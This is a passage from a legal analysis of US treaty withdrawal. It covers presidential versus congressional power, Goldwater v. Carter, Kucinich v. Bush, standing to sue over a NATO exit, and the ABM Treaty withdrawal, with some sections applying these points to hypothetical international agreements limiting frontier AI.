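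President Coolidge withdrew from a convention with Mexico on smuggling in 1927 without asking Congress, and such exits became normal under Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt ended a commercial treaty with Italy in 1936, Kennedy ended one with Cuba, and Reagan ended one with Nicaragua. Clinton ended a tax treaty with Malta. Obama gave notice in 2016 that the United States would leave a Pacific tuna treaty, then revoked the notice after further negotiations. Few such exits caused any constitutional argument. The main exception was President Carter's decision in 1978 to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, which led to *Goldwater v. Carter*. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right.

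Bradley (2014) emphasises in *Treaty Termination and Historical Gloss* that there was no single turning point. Executive officials made claims and acted on them while Congress did nothing, and most lawyers came to accept those claims over several decades. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III*, Bradley suggests some causes. The United States was playing a larger part in the world and making many more treaties, which increasingly had withdrawal clauses. State Department lawyers and academics helped turn the growing list of examples into a legal position, and from the 1930s the Supreme Court deferred more to presidents in general.

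Bradley acknowledges that this is a change in what people understood the Constitution to require, since nineteenth-century presidents generally acted as if they needed approval. Anyone who thinks the earlier understanding was correct can argue that later presidents broke the rule until people forgot it.

### The case for the president

Presidents' best argument for withdrawing from a treaty alone is historical gloss, which means reading the Constitution in light of how Congress and presidents have long behaved. The Supreme Court has often given weight to long practice when the text is unclear. The Senate also keeps approving treaties with withdrawal clauses without reserving a vote on their use, although it knows that presidents claim the power to invoke them alone.

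OLC adds that carrying out a treaty includes carrying out its withdrawal clause. On this view, when the Senate consents to a treaty that allows exit on six months' notice, it also consents to the president's giving that notice. This inference is reasonable but not inevitable, because a withdrawal clause gives the United States a right to leave but doesn't settle which part of the government may use it.

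OLC also relies on the president's position as the country's only official voice abroad. John Marshall, the future chief justice, told the House of Representatives in 1800 that the president was the nation's "sole organ" in its external relations. But someone can speak for a country without deciding its policy, as an ambassador does. Commentary reproduced in The ALI Adviser's *Authority to Suspend, Terminate, or Withdraw from Treaties* accepts that leaving a treaty is closely tied to diplomacy, but warns that Marshall's phrase may understate Congress's powers over foreign relations.

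A more ambitious theory holds that the opening words of Article II, which give the president "the executive Power", include every executive power over foreign affairs that the Constitution does not assign elsewhere, including the power to end treaties. Yoo and Delahunty (2001) relied on this theory when they advised the Bush White House in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*. Bradley doubts the theory, having found no mention of it in the states' debates over ratifying the Constitution. No president claimed the power on that basis in the first hundred years either, which would be odd if the framers had plainly given it to them.

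The comparison with dismissing officials has some textual appeal, because the clause on appointments comes immediately after the one on treaties. Harold Koh, a Yale professor and former chief lawyer at the State Department, rejects it in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018). Koh argues that presidents must be able to fire subordinates to run the executive branch and see that the laws are carried out, whereas a president who ends a treaty is undoing a law. *Presidential Power to Exit Treaties*, a critical reply to Koh in Just Security co-written by a legal scholar who helped draft the American Law Institute's restatement of the law, also concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

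Another argument is that Congress can pass a statute over a president's veto, but it can't make the country join a treaty that the president opposes. Bradley infers that a treaty arguably can't stay in place without the president's approval either. An appeals court noted in the Taiwan case that nobody had found a treaty that had continued in force over a president's opposition.

Lapointe (2020), in *Treaty Termination and the Presidency*, objects to a related claim, that the president may undo a treaty because the president takes the last step in ratifying it. Lapointe points out that Congress takes the last step in enacting a statute when it overrides a veto, but that this doesn't entitle it to repeal the statute by a simple vote of its own. A further problem with Bradley's inference is that it would also let the Senate end a treaty by changing its mind, since a treaty needs the Senate's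 consent as well as the president's to begin.

### The case for Congress

Opponents of letting a president withdraw without Congress start with the same argument as Jefferson. The Supremacy Clause lists treaties alongside federal statutes as the "supreme Law of the Land", and a president can't repeal a statute alone. Lapointe adds that the Constitution requires a supermajority for only seven kinds of decision, including constitutional amendments and convictions after impeachment. Treaties are also on that list, which suggests that the framers took them very seriously, and it would be strange if one person could then cancel them.

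Defenders of presidential power answer that the Supremacy Clause was meant to put treaties and statutes above state law and didn't make the two alike in every respect. They can also plausibly explain the two-thirds vote. Bradley notes that the framers made treaties hard to enter partly because they feared foreign entanglements. That fear gave them no obvious reason to make treaties equally hard to leave.

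Koh's alternative is the mirror principle, under which leaving an agreement requires the same degree of legislative approval as joining it. A president could end an agreement made on presidential authority alone, but would need legislators' approval to leave one that they had helped to make. In a real emergency, Koh would allow a president to suspend an agreement for a limited time while making the case to Congress for withdrawal.

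Koh supports the principle with the American rule that when a treaty and a statute conflict, courts apply the later one, so displacing either takes another act of lawmaking. The reply in Just Security points out that this rule does not require matching procedures. An ordinary act of Congress can override, within the United States, a treaty that needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a new treaty can override a statute without a vote in the House of Representatives.

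Koh also cites two foreign rulings from 2017. The UK Supreme Court held that ministers needed Parliament's approval before they could start leaving the European Union, and a South African court cancelled the government's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court because parliament had not approved it. Bradley and Helfer, in *Treaty Exit in the United States*, doubt that either ruling helps much in interpreting the US Constitution. British ministers don't need Parliament's consent to make treaties, so the British ruling can't really rest on Koh's principle that leaving a treaty should require the same kind of approval as joining it. It depended on how deeply EU law had become part of British law, and the United States belongs to no comparable organization. The South African judges did apply something like Koh's principle, but under a much newer constitution with detailed rules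 on treaties, and they didn't consider the main American arguments against it.

The mirror principle is a weak description of existing US law, because no US court ruling that survived appeal has adopted it and presidents have ignored it for decades. It is clearly fair, though, and Congress could adopt it now for any agreement it cared about.

### How good is the historical record?

The president's case depends heavily on past practice, so critics have challenged how much that practice proves. Koh relies on a test that Justice Felix Frankfurter set out in 1952, under which executive practice can influence the Constitution's meaning only if it is systematic and unbroken, and if Congress has long known about it and never questioned it. Most of the treaties that presidents have ended were minor, and few in Congress wanted to keep them. When Koh was writing, no general law required a president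 to tell Congress about leaving a treaty, so legislators may sometimes have been silent because they hadn't noticed.

The Supreme Court has also struck down practices with more past examples. From 1932, Congress put 295 "legislative vetoes" into nearly 200 statutes, which let it cancel executive decisions without passing a new law. The court held such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

A newer challenge concerns a State Department list that lawyers often cite as a record of presidents ending treaties alone. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises a private discussion in July 2026 among academics, former government lawyers and congressional staff, in which one participant described research into the list. Many of the entries turned out to be Bancroft conventions, old treaties about the citizenship of naturalised emigrants. Supreme Court decisions had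 made these treaties unenforceable, and the government ended them in consultation with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

The summary doesn't identify the speaker or the study, so it is hard to judge how much of the list the research undermines. If the research is right, many supposedly unilateral exits show only that presidents can end defunct treaties when senators don't object. But informal consultation with a committee falls far short of a two-thirds vote, and the exits from treaties with Italy, Cuba and Nicaragua don't depend on the Bancroft conventions.

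The record therefore strongly supports presidents when Congress is silent and the treaty isn't especially important, but supports them much less when Congress actively wants to stay in. The Ford administration's 1975 notice that the United States would leave the International Labour Organization (ILO) falls in between. A number of senators and representatives opposed the decision, but apparently nobody in either house argued that it needed congressional approval, and critics can't explain that silence by saying that Congress didn't know or didn't care.

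### The Restatement's position

The American Law Institute publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often consult but need not follow. Section 313 of its fourth Restatement of foreign relations law (section 113 in draft) provides that, "according to established practice", the president may act for the United States in suspending, ending or withdrawing from treaties. Bradley was one of the scholars who drafted it.

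The rule covers exits that the treaty's terms or international law would justify, and the practice behind it does not necessarily support anything broader. The commentary to the draft also says that the reasons for letting presidents act alone do not suggest that Congress or the Senate cannot limit withdrawal. Bradley likewise thinks presidents hold the power alongside Congress, so Congress could restrict it by statute, or the Senate could restrict it by attaching a condition to its consent. OLC has recently taken a much stronger view of presidential power, but it reaches the same result as the Restatement where no such limit exists.

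*Could the President Unilaterally Terminate All International Agreements?*, a chapter on section 313, points out that the drafters limited the section to Article II treaties. Most binding American agreements take other forms.

### Agreements approved by Congress

The argument about repealing laws looks stronger for a congressional-executive agreement, because there is a statute involved. Yoo, who had defended broad presidential power over Article II treaties, objected that letting a president end one of these agreements would create a "heretofore unknown power" to terminate statutes. According to Leynov (2023), the objection applies equally to agreements that Congress approved after negotiation and to those it authorised in advance. But it is surely weaker for those authorised in advance, because a general statute covering a whole class of agreements remains in force when a president ends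 one of them.

OLC wrote its opinion on this question in October 2018, when President Trump was threatening to leave NAFTA, but the government didn't release it until December 2020 (Klehm, 2020, *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*). The opinion's central point is that a congressional-executive agreement consists of two separate instruments: an agreement with other countries and an American statute approving it. Leaving the agreement therefore doesn't repeal the statute, though Congress may have written the statute to lapse when the country leaves.

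The rest of the opinion is about what Congress had agreed to. Article 2205 of NAFTA allowed any member to leave on six months' notice, and Congress approved the whole text without limiting who could use that article. The Office of Legal Counsel showed that Congress knew how to reserve a role for itself when it wanted one. For instance, a 1960 law on carrying mail across US territory let either the president or Congress cancel the privilege. The statute approving an earlier trade agreement with Canada required the president to submit a report if he decided *not* to use a particular right to terminate it, which makes sense only if Congress assumed the decision was his.

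There were also precedents for withdrawing without Congress, though fewer than for treaties. Congress had approved US membership of the ILO and of UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, by statute. Ford gave notice that the US would leave the ILO, and Reagan and Trump each gave notice that it would leave UNESCO, all without asking Congress.

Peck (2019), in *Withdrawing from NAFTA*, reached the opposite conclusion while the OLC opinion was still secret. Peck accepted that other countries would have to treat a presidential withdrawal as valid, but thought the president probably lacked the authority to withdraw under American law. An earlier Congressional Research Service report found no statute that expressly allowed a president to end NAFTA alone, and thought it unclear whether Congress had allowed it by implication. Much of the disagreement is about what to infer when Congress hasn't said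 whether a president may withdraw alone. OLC infers permission because the agreement had an exit clause, while its opponents want explicit permission.

Bradley has a fairly convincing answer to the argument that foreign trade belongs to Congress. Presidents and the Senate have long made commercial treaties without the House, and presidents have ended such treaties alone. It would also be odd if an agreement approved by simple majorities were harder for a president to leave than a treaty that needed two thirds of the Senate.

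OLC's division between agreement and statute is weak where ending an agreement also ends the effect of a statute. NAFTA's statute gave trade benefits to Canada and Mexico only while the agreement was in force between them and the United States, so a president's notice of withdrawal would have changed American tariff law. OLC replied that Congress had chosen to make the benefits conditional, so the president would be carrying out the statute. That seems right as far as it goes, and it means Congress can decide in advance how much a withdrawal will undo. If Congress approved an AI agreement together with safety rules for American developers, it could make the rules expire with the agreement or keep them in force without it.

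### Agreements made by the president alone

Koh and Bradley generally agree that presidents can end sole executive agreements alone, at least while Congress is silent, but they disagree about which agreements count. Koh considers sole executive agreements rare, because presidents usually act in areas where Congress has already passed laws. On that reasoning, a president would need some congressional involvement to leave the Paris Agreement, because Congress had supported international climate talks. The same would be true of the Iran nuclear deal, even though it was a political commitment, because it depended on sanctions powers that Congress had delegated. The reply in Just Security suggests that this stretches the idea that the process for leaving an agreement should mirror the process for joining it. Koh's approach would also be hard to apply, because lawyers would have to decide how much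 general encouragement from Congress turns a president's promise into a joint one.

### Speed and credibility

Both sides also make practical arguments. A president can act faster than Congress and usually knows more about whether another country is cheating. Bradley argues that the threat to leave in response to a breach would be much weaker if a president first had to win a vote. If the other party is secretly violating an arms agreement, for example, the United States may not want to keep complying while senators hold hearings.

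Urgency is a better argument for suspending an agreement than for leaving it, and Koh's emergency exception would cover most of the hard cases. Withdrawal clauses usually require a wait of months or a year anyway, and Bradley notes that even aggressive presidents have accepted those waits. Congress could often vote in that time, though it might not.

Koh's main practical argument is about credibility. A government has less reason to make concessions for a deal if it knows the next president can cancel it, so limiting the current president's power to withdraw could help every later president negotiate. The argument was stronger in 2018 than it would have been during the Cold War, when foreign policy changed less from one administration to the next.

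But a legal rule would also change how presidents make agreements. According to the reply in Just Security, presidents might avoid Congress and claim more power to act alone if going to Congress made an agreement harder to leave. The country could then have more agreements that a successor can end alone. Koh would answer that partners might insist on congressional approval for the added security, and some probably would. But a partner that was in a hurry, or that doubted the Senate would ever agree, might settle for the president's signature.

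## What did Goldwater v. Carter decide, and could a court stop an exit today?

*Goldwater v. Carter* is the only case about leaving a treaty that has reached the Supreme Court, and it did not settle who may decide to leave. In December 1979 the justices ordered the dismissal of a lawsuit over President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan, without agreeing on a reason. Today a court would probably hear a challenge if Congress had forbidden the exit by statute and the person suing stood to lose a job or a contract. If Congress had said nothing, the case would more likely be dismissed, as Goldwater's was.

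### The defence treaty with Taiwan

The United States made the treaty in 1954 with the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan. Article X let either side end it one year after giving notice. By 1978 Carter was moving towards recognising the People's Republic in Beijing as the government of China. Members of Congress guessed that this might require ending the treaty, and Congress passed a non-binding provision calling for consultation before any change. On 23 December 1978, without asking for a vote, Carter gave notice that the treaty would end on 1 January 1980.

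Eight senators, a former senator and sixteen members of the House sued, with Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator from Arizona, as lead plaintiff. They argued that Carter needed the consent of either two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses.

Judge Oliver Gasch, of the federal district court in Washington, dismissed the suit on 6 June 1979 because the Senate was still considering the matter and might resolve it without a court. Within hours the Senate voted 59 to 35 to amend a non-binding resolution with wording that required Senate approval to end any mutual defence treaty. Senators then argued about whether the wording covered the Taiwan treaty, and they never held a final vote on the resolution.

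That was enough for Judge Gasch to change course in October. He held in *Goldwater v. Carter* that the notice had no effect without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses of Congress. He reasoned that the "party" that could give notice under Article X was the United States, not the president alone, and that it would be odd if presidents could cancel a treaty when they cannot amend one without the Senate. Gasch also barred the Secretary of State and his subordinates from carrying out the notice, but issued no order against Carter.

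The government won on appeal in the D.C. Circuit's *Senator Barry Goldwater et al. v. James Earl Carter* (1979), where four of the seven judges upheld Carter's notice. They relied on a combination of facts: the treaty had an exit clause, the Senate had reserved no role in using it, and the United States had stopped recognising the government on the other side. They expressly left open whether an exit clause alone would be enough if a president gave notice of leaving NATO, which would involve no change of recognition.

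### Nine justices and no common reason

The Supreme Court acted on 13 December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty was due to end. Without hearing argument, it took the case, vacated (cancelled) the appeals court's judgment and told the district court to dismiss the complaint. Six justices voted for that result, but the opinions in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) show that they agreed on little else.

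| Justices | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart, Stevens | Dismiss | The dispute is a political question |
| Powell | Dismiss | The dispute is not ripe, because Congress has taken no official position |
| Marshall | Dismiss | None given |
| Blackmun, White | Hear argument first | The issues are too substantial to decide without it |
| Brennan | Uphold Carter's termination | The president alone decides which governments to recognise |

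A reason normally needs five votes to bind other courts, and Rehnquist's had four. Powell rejected it outright, and so did Brennan.

Powell thought the suit came too early. A few members of Congress had sued, but neither house had formally opposed the president, and Powell did not want judges to step in before the two branches had reached an impasse. If Congress had challenged Carter "by appropriate formal action", he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. Congress took such formal action in 2023, when it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO on their own.

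If Congress had done so for Taiwan, at most five justices would have voted to dismiss the case in 1979, including Marshall, whose reasons are unknown. Nobody can therefore fairly cite *Goldwater* as a ruling that courts must stay out even when a statute forbids the exit. The 1979 count does not predict how the Court would vote today, because none of those nine justices is still on it.

Brennan was the only justice to say that Carter had the power to end the treaty, and he did so on narrow grounds. The treaty rested on the view that Taiwan's government was the legitimate government of China. Carter had abandoned that view, and Brennan considered ending the treaty a necessary part of recognising Beijing. This reasoning would not help a president who wanted to leave an agreement with a government the United States still recognised.

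Blackmun thought the approaching deadline did not matter, because if the president lacked the power to end the treaty, the notice had no legal effect and the treaty would continue. This argument has come up again in the debate about NATO.

In *Goldwater*, the Supreme Court did not uphold a presidential power to withdraw from treaties. It vacated the one appellate ruling in Carter's favour, and Rehnquist explained that this was to keep a decision the courts should never have made from having legal consequences. The case is often remembered as a win for the presidency, and a 2002 article in Legal Times, published during a dispute over another treaty, noted the general belief that Congress had "lost". Congress did lose in practice, because the treaty ended on schedule.

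### Political questions and the passport case

The political question doctrine is the rule that courts leave certain disputes to Congress and the president. The usual test comes from *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 case about voting districts, which listed six signs of a political question:

- the text of the Constitution commits the issue to another branch;
- there are no workable legal standards for deciding it;
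- a court would first have to make a policy choice that is not for judges;
- a decision would show a lack of respect for another branch;
- there is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made;
- conflicting answers from different branches could cause embarrassment.

Any one of the signs listed in *Baker v. Carr* can be enough to make a case a political question, which courts will not decide. A connection with foreign affairs is not one of those signs, and the Court warned in *Baker* against treating every case that has one as a political question.

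Rehnquist relied mainly on the lack of legal standards. The Constitution has no rule for ending treaties, and different treaties might call for different procedures. He compared the case to *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), in which the Court left it to Congress to decide whether a state could ratify a constitutional amendment it had earlier rejected. He thought the argument for courts staying out was even stronger when the treaty was a promise to defend another country by force.

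In reply, Powell imagined a president announcing that a defence treaty would take effect even though the Senate had rejected it. He thought Rehnquist's approach would require a court to call that a political question too. The example is a little unfair, since Rehnquist's argument depended on the fact that the Constitution does not specify how treaties end, and it does specify how they are made. But Powell was right that judges often have to work out who holds a power that the text does not mention.

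The Court came much closer to Powell's view in 2012. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to follow it, because the United States took no position on who was sovereign in Jerusalem. When the family of a boy named Zivotofsky sued, two lower courts called the dispute a political question. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that it was not, according to SCOTUSblog's *M.B.Z. v. Clinton*.

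In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, the family asked the courts to enforce a statute, not to choose a policy on Jerusalem. The Supreme Court therefore had to decide only whether the statute was constitutional, a kind of question courts routinely answer. Chief Justice Roberts found the necessary standards in the Constitution's text, its structure and the historical record, even though the Constitution does not expressly mention a power to recognise foreign states. That considerably weakens Rehnquist's reasoning, because silence in the text no longer shows that judges lack standards to apply.

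The decision's reach is less certain. Broeg, in *Leaving the Twilight Zone*, argues that a statute protecting a treaty creates a different kind of dispute, to which none of the *Baker* factors applies. The Congressional Research Service, more cautiously, expects courts to be less likely to dismiss a NATO case on this ground, but notes that the government could still cite Rehnquist's remarks about military commitments. Justice Sotomayor, in a separate opinion quoted in Lawfare's *Supreme Court Holds No Political Question in Zivotofsky*, wrote that a case might still be unfit for a court if the evidence on both sides were so unhelpful that a decision would be guesswork, though she expected this to happen very rarely.

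Broeg's argument seems the better one where Congress has plainly forbidden an exit. Where it has not, *Zivotofsky* helps a challenger much less, because there is no statute to enforce. A challenger who gets into court can also still lose. The Zivotofsky family lost three years after the justices let their case proceed, when the Court struck down the passport law.

### Kucinich v. Bush

Members of Congress went back to court in 2002 after President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. On 11 June, two days before the exit took effect, 32 members of the House, led by Dennis Kucinich of Ohio, sued Bush and the secretaries of state and defence. Fox News reported 31 plaintiffs, all Democrats except for one independent, in *Administration Seeks Dismissal of ABM Treaty Suit*.

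Five days before suing, Kucinich offered a resolution urging Bush to seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal of the ruling.

Judge John Bates dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* on 30 December 2002, more than six months after the treaty had ended. He held that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that the dispute was in any case a political question. On the political question, he acknowledged that no rationale in *Goldwater* had won a majority and that the case had no obviously binding holding, but he found Rehnquist's opinion persuasive and followed it.

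The plaintiffs decided in mid-January not to appeal (Arms Control Association 2003), so no higher court reviewed the decision. The ruling is one trial judge's view, issued ten years before *Zivotofsky*, in a case where Congress had passed no law against the exit. Its reasoning on standing has held up better than the rest.

### Can members of Congress sue?

To have standing to sue, a person must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete and personal injury. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a court must be able to remedy it. A citizen's wish that the government obey the law is not enough.

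The main obstacle to a suit by members of Congress is *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). A few legislators had voted against a law that let presidents cancel individual items of spending. After it passed, they sued, arguing that it reduced their power. The Supreme Court held that any loss fell on Congress as an institution and on every member equally, so these members had no personal stake. It also gave some weight to the fact that neither house had authorised them to sue.

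Bates thought Kucinich's case was nearly identical. The plaintiffs had conceded that every member of the House and Senate shared their injury, and the House had not authorised the suit. They also had other ways to put pressure on Bush, such as refusing to fund missile defences or, as a last resort, impeachment.

Wachtel objects in *Revisiting Goldwater v. Carter* that the legislators in *Raines* had voted on the law they disliked, while Bush never gave Congress a vote on leaving the ABM Treaty. The objection has some merit, but the distinction comes from the appeals court's ruling on the Taiwan treaty, and the Supreme Court vacated that ruling long before *Raines* tightened the rules on when legislators can sue. Congress could also have passed a law against leaving the ABM Treaty, but had not.

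Courts make one exception for legislators, allowing them to sue when an official has nullified their votes. In *Coleman*, Kansas state senators had voted against ratifying a constitutional amendment, and the lieutenant governor broke the tie in its favour. The senators could sue because their votes would otherwise have defeated it.

Some lawyers hope to use that exception for treaties. Participants in the July 2026 session that Brookings summarised discussed a suit by 34 senators, enough to deny a treaty a two-thirds majority when all 100 are present. If the mirror principle is right, a president who withdraws unilaterally deprives those senators of their power to block the exit.

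Five of the seven judges accepted a version of this argument in the Taiwan case. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a minority of that size had no other remedy, because it could not pass a resolution or even force a vote on one. Chief Judge Wright disagreed, arguing that Congress suffers no injury until it has taken final action and the president has defied it. Until then, he reasoned, the senators' real complaint is against colleagues who would not act.

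*Raines* has strengthened Wright's position. The theory also fits badly with the NATO statute, which lets the United States leave if two thirds of the Senate consent or if Congress passes an ordinary act. The 34 senators would have to argue that leaving by ordinary act is unconstitutional, and so attack part of the law that protects the treaty. Even if a court let them sue, they would still have to prove the mirror principle on the merits.

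A suit by a whole chamber looks more practical. The House or Senate could authorise one by simple resolution, without the other chamber or the president. In a case over money for the border wall, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the House could sue to defend Congress's control of spending. The NATO statute also bans spending on withdrawal, so a chamber might be able to make the same argument. Congress as a whole could authorise a suit too, though it apparently never has.

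However, a chamber needs a majority to act, and the president's party may control it. An early version of the NATO statute addressed litigation in advance, but the negotiators removed that language. Participants in the Brookings session said that some people were uneasy about committing Congress to lawsuits decades ahead, and that the negotiators eventually had to drop the language or lose the whole provision.

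A harder legal problem is that past cases suggest Congress can sue only over an injury to its constitutional powers, not merely because a president has broken a statute. Yet most participants thought the statute was the stronger argument on the merits. One suggested a way around this using Justice Jackson's Youngstown framework, under which presidential power is weakest when the president acts against a statute. On this view, the NATO law changes the constitutional balance between the branches, so a president who defies it also violates the Constitution. No court has ruled on this argument.

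### Private plaintiffs

A suit by a person or company with money at stake would avoid most of these problems and weaken one of Rehnquist's arguments. He distinguished the Taiwan case from *Youngstown*, the 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, partly because private litigants had brought *Youngstown*. He thought Congress and the president had other ways to defend their interests, while private litigants could defend theirs only in court.

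The difficulty is finding the right person, because most American dealings with NATO go through the executive branch, which would not sue itself. The Brookings session produced a list of candidates:

- **NATO's own American staff.** They must be citizens of a member country, so an exit could cost them their jobs. There may be fewer than 100 of them, and NATO could remove their injury by changing its personnel rules.
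- **Virginia.** Old Dominion University and the city of Norfolk appear to have contracts with a NATO command based there.
- **Defence contractors.** Those that deal directly with NATO or its agencies have a clear financial injury but little appetite for suing the administration.
- **Small technology firms.** Some have awards from DIANA, a NATO innovation programme. More of their revenue is at stake, which might make them more willing.

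Participants also mentioned European contractors, journalists who travel with NATO forces, and NATO or its other members, which could at least file supporting briefs.

Other statutes may strengthen a private claim, because interfering with a right that a statute creates can count as an injury. Congress has passed laws that give NATO staff and their families special visas and simplify some sales to NATO countries. The Congressional Research Service notes that an exit might leave people's rights under these laws in doubt.

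### Timing and remedies

The best time for a plaintiff to sue is between the president's notice of withdrawal and the exit itself, a period that lasts one year for NATO. If the president has only threatened to leave, a court may find the dispute unripe, meaning that it is too early to decide. Once the exit has taken effect, the government can argue that the case is moot, meaning that there is nothing left to decide.

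A one-year notice period leaves little time for litigation. Goldwater's case took almost all of it to go through three courts, and the last of them heard no argument. Some participants in the Brookings session thought the time pressure was less severe than it looks because, as Blackmun also argued, an unlawful notice may never start the notice period. That may be correct in an American court, but other governments could still treat the year as running, and a plaintiff who waited would be taking a risk.

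The parties would have little to dispute about the facts of a withdrawal, so they could ask for a quick judgment on the law alone. But when the government loses in a lower court, it now often goes straight to the Supreme Court for an emergency order. Participants warned that challengers might get only one chance to present their arguments in full.

They also advised against suing the president personally, because a fight over whether a court can give orders to a president might reach the Supreme Court first and delay the rest of the case. The United States is the depositary of the North Atlantic Treaty, so challengers could instead sue the State Department officials who pass on withdrawal notices and keep the list of members. Gasch's 1979 order was similarly against the Secretary of State.

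Participants preferred a remedy declaring that the notice was legally insufficient and that the United States was still a member. They hoped NATO's governing council could then rely on that declaration, and they cited the World Health Organization, which they said has maintained that the United States did not validly leave because it had not paid its dues. They also asked whether the Vienna Convention's narrow rule on flawed consent to a treaty could be extended to cover an exit. An American judgment would be the best evidence for that argument.

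If a court ruled against a withdrawal, it could do less about what the administration did afterwards. The North Atlantic Treaty requires few specific actions of its members, so an administration could obey the judgment and still refuse to take part in exercises or fill key posts.

### Analysis: who could sue over an AI agreement?

No court has considered an exit from an AI agreement, so any answer has to be inferred from the treaty cases. Almost certainly nobody could get a court to stop the United States from ending the political commitments it has made so far, because ending them breaks no legal duty. A company might sue over a contract it lost as a result, but the suit would not keep the commitment in place.

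A binding treaty would be different. Suppose one limited the training of very powerful models and set up an international inspectorate. If only citizens of member countries could work for the inspectorate, its American staff might lose their jobs after a US exit. Companies that sold it monitoring equipment or testing services could lose contracts. These workers and companies would probably be the best plaintiffs, for the same reasons as NATO's staff and suppliers.

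AI developers are less promising plaintiffs. Some would welcome an exit that freed them from the treaty's limits. Others might lose access to foreign markets that the treaty had opened, but the government would argue that foreign regulators had caused the loss. Large developers may also be reluctant to sue an administration they depend on for contracts and export licences.

If the treaty did reduce the risk of a catastrophe, the general public would have the most to lose from an exit but would be among the least likely to get a hearing in court. Courts usually regard such a danger as too general to support a lawsuit, because everyone shares it, and too speculative, because it depends on what other governments and companies do later.

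Congress's options for suing would depend on the form of the agreement. For an Article II treaty, the Senate could authorise a suit, or 34 senators, enough to block a treaty, could try to sue on their own. For a congressional-executive agreement, either house could claim an injury, but a minority of senators would have no special claim because the agreement needed only a simple majority. If the president had made the agreement alone, Congress would struggle to show an injury. In every case the claim would be much stronger if a statute prohibited the exit.

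Even a well-placed plaintiff could run out of time. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires only about three months' notice, and Judge Bates took more than six months to dismiss Kucinich's suit. The depositary would often be a foreign or international official whom an American court could not command, so challengers would have to sue the State Department officials who send the notice. Ideally they would sue before the notice went out, but a judge might well find the case unripe at that point.

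If the plaintiffs overcame these obstacles and won, the United States would still be a party to the treaty under American law. But a judge could not easily check whether American intelligence agencies were telling the inspectorate what they knew about a dangerous model.

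## How did presidents leave the ABM Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal, and what did the other side do?

President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving Russia the six months' notice the treaty required. President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 by announcing it on television and ordering officials to restore sanctions. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2, while the Iran deal was a political commitment that majorities in both houses opposed. Congress stopped neither withdrawal. Russia's and Iran's responses depended less on the legal form of the agreements than on how much each country had lost and how quickly it could act.

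### What the ABM Treaty limited

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on ways to shoot down long-range nuclear missiles. Officials feared that this would speed up the arms race, since each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. A country with good defences might also be tempted to strike first, expecting to survive the retaliation. On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, under which each country would stay largely undefended against these missiles.

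Article I of the ABM Treaty (1972) prohibited missile defence of a country's whole territory. Article III let each country protect two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut that to one area. The Soviet Union defended Moscow and the United States defended silos in North Dakota. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The Bush administration particularly disliked Article V because it wanted to test such systems.

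Under Article XV, the ABM Treaty had no end date, but either country could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to give six months' notice and describe the events. The words "if it decides" left the judgement to the departing country, so the other side could dispute its reasons but not overrule them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar clause for a future AI agreement and recommends four months' notice. That is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, and it is meant to give members time to react if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

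### Bush's notice

Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), he argued that the treaty kept the government from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue states". He also repeated a pledge to cut the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads, and said he and President Vladimir Putin agreed that the withdrawal would not harm Russia's security.

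The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* includes the formal note. The State Department cited three extraordinary events: the spread of weapons of mass destruction to new states and groups, the evident willingness of some of them to use such weapons against the United States, and several countries' development of long-range missiles. The department observed that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist in 1991, but it used the exit clause rather than claim that the treaty had lapsed. As a precaution, it sent the same note to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

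The stated reasons were open to argument, since other countries had been working on missiles for years and the September attackers had used airliners. But Wachtel considers it safe to assume that the attacks met Article XV's test of "extraordinary events", and notes that Russia did not challenge the legality of the exit. In a statement that Russia's UN ambassador circulated the next day, Putin accepted that the treaty gave each side a right to leave (Lavrov (2001), in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). He added that Washington had repeatedly proposed a joint withdrawal, which Russia had refused. A joint withdrawal would not have required extraordinary events, and Bush would not have been accused of acting alone.

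### What Congress did with six months

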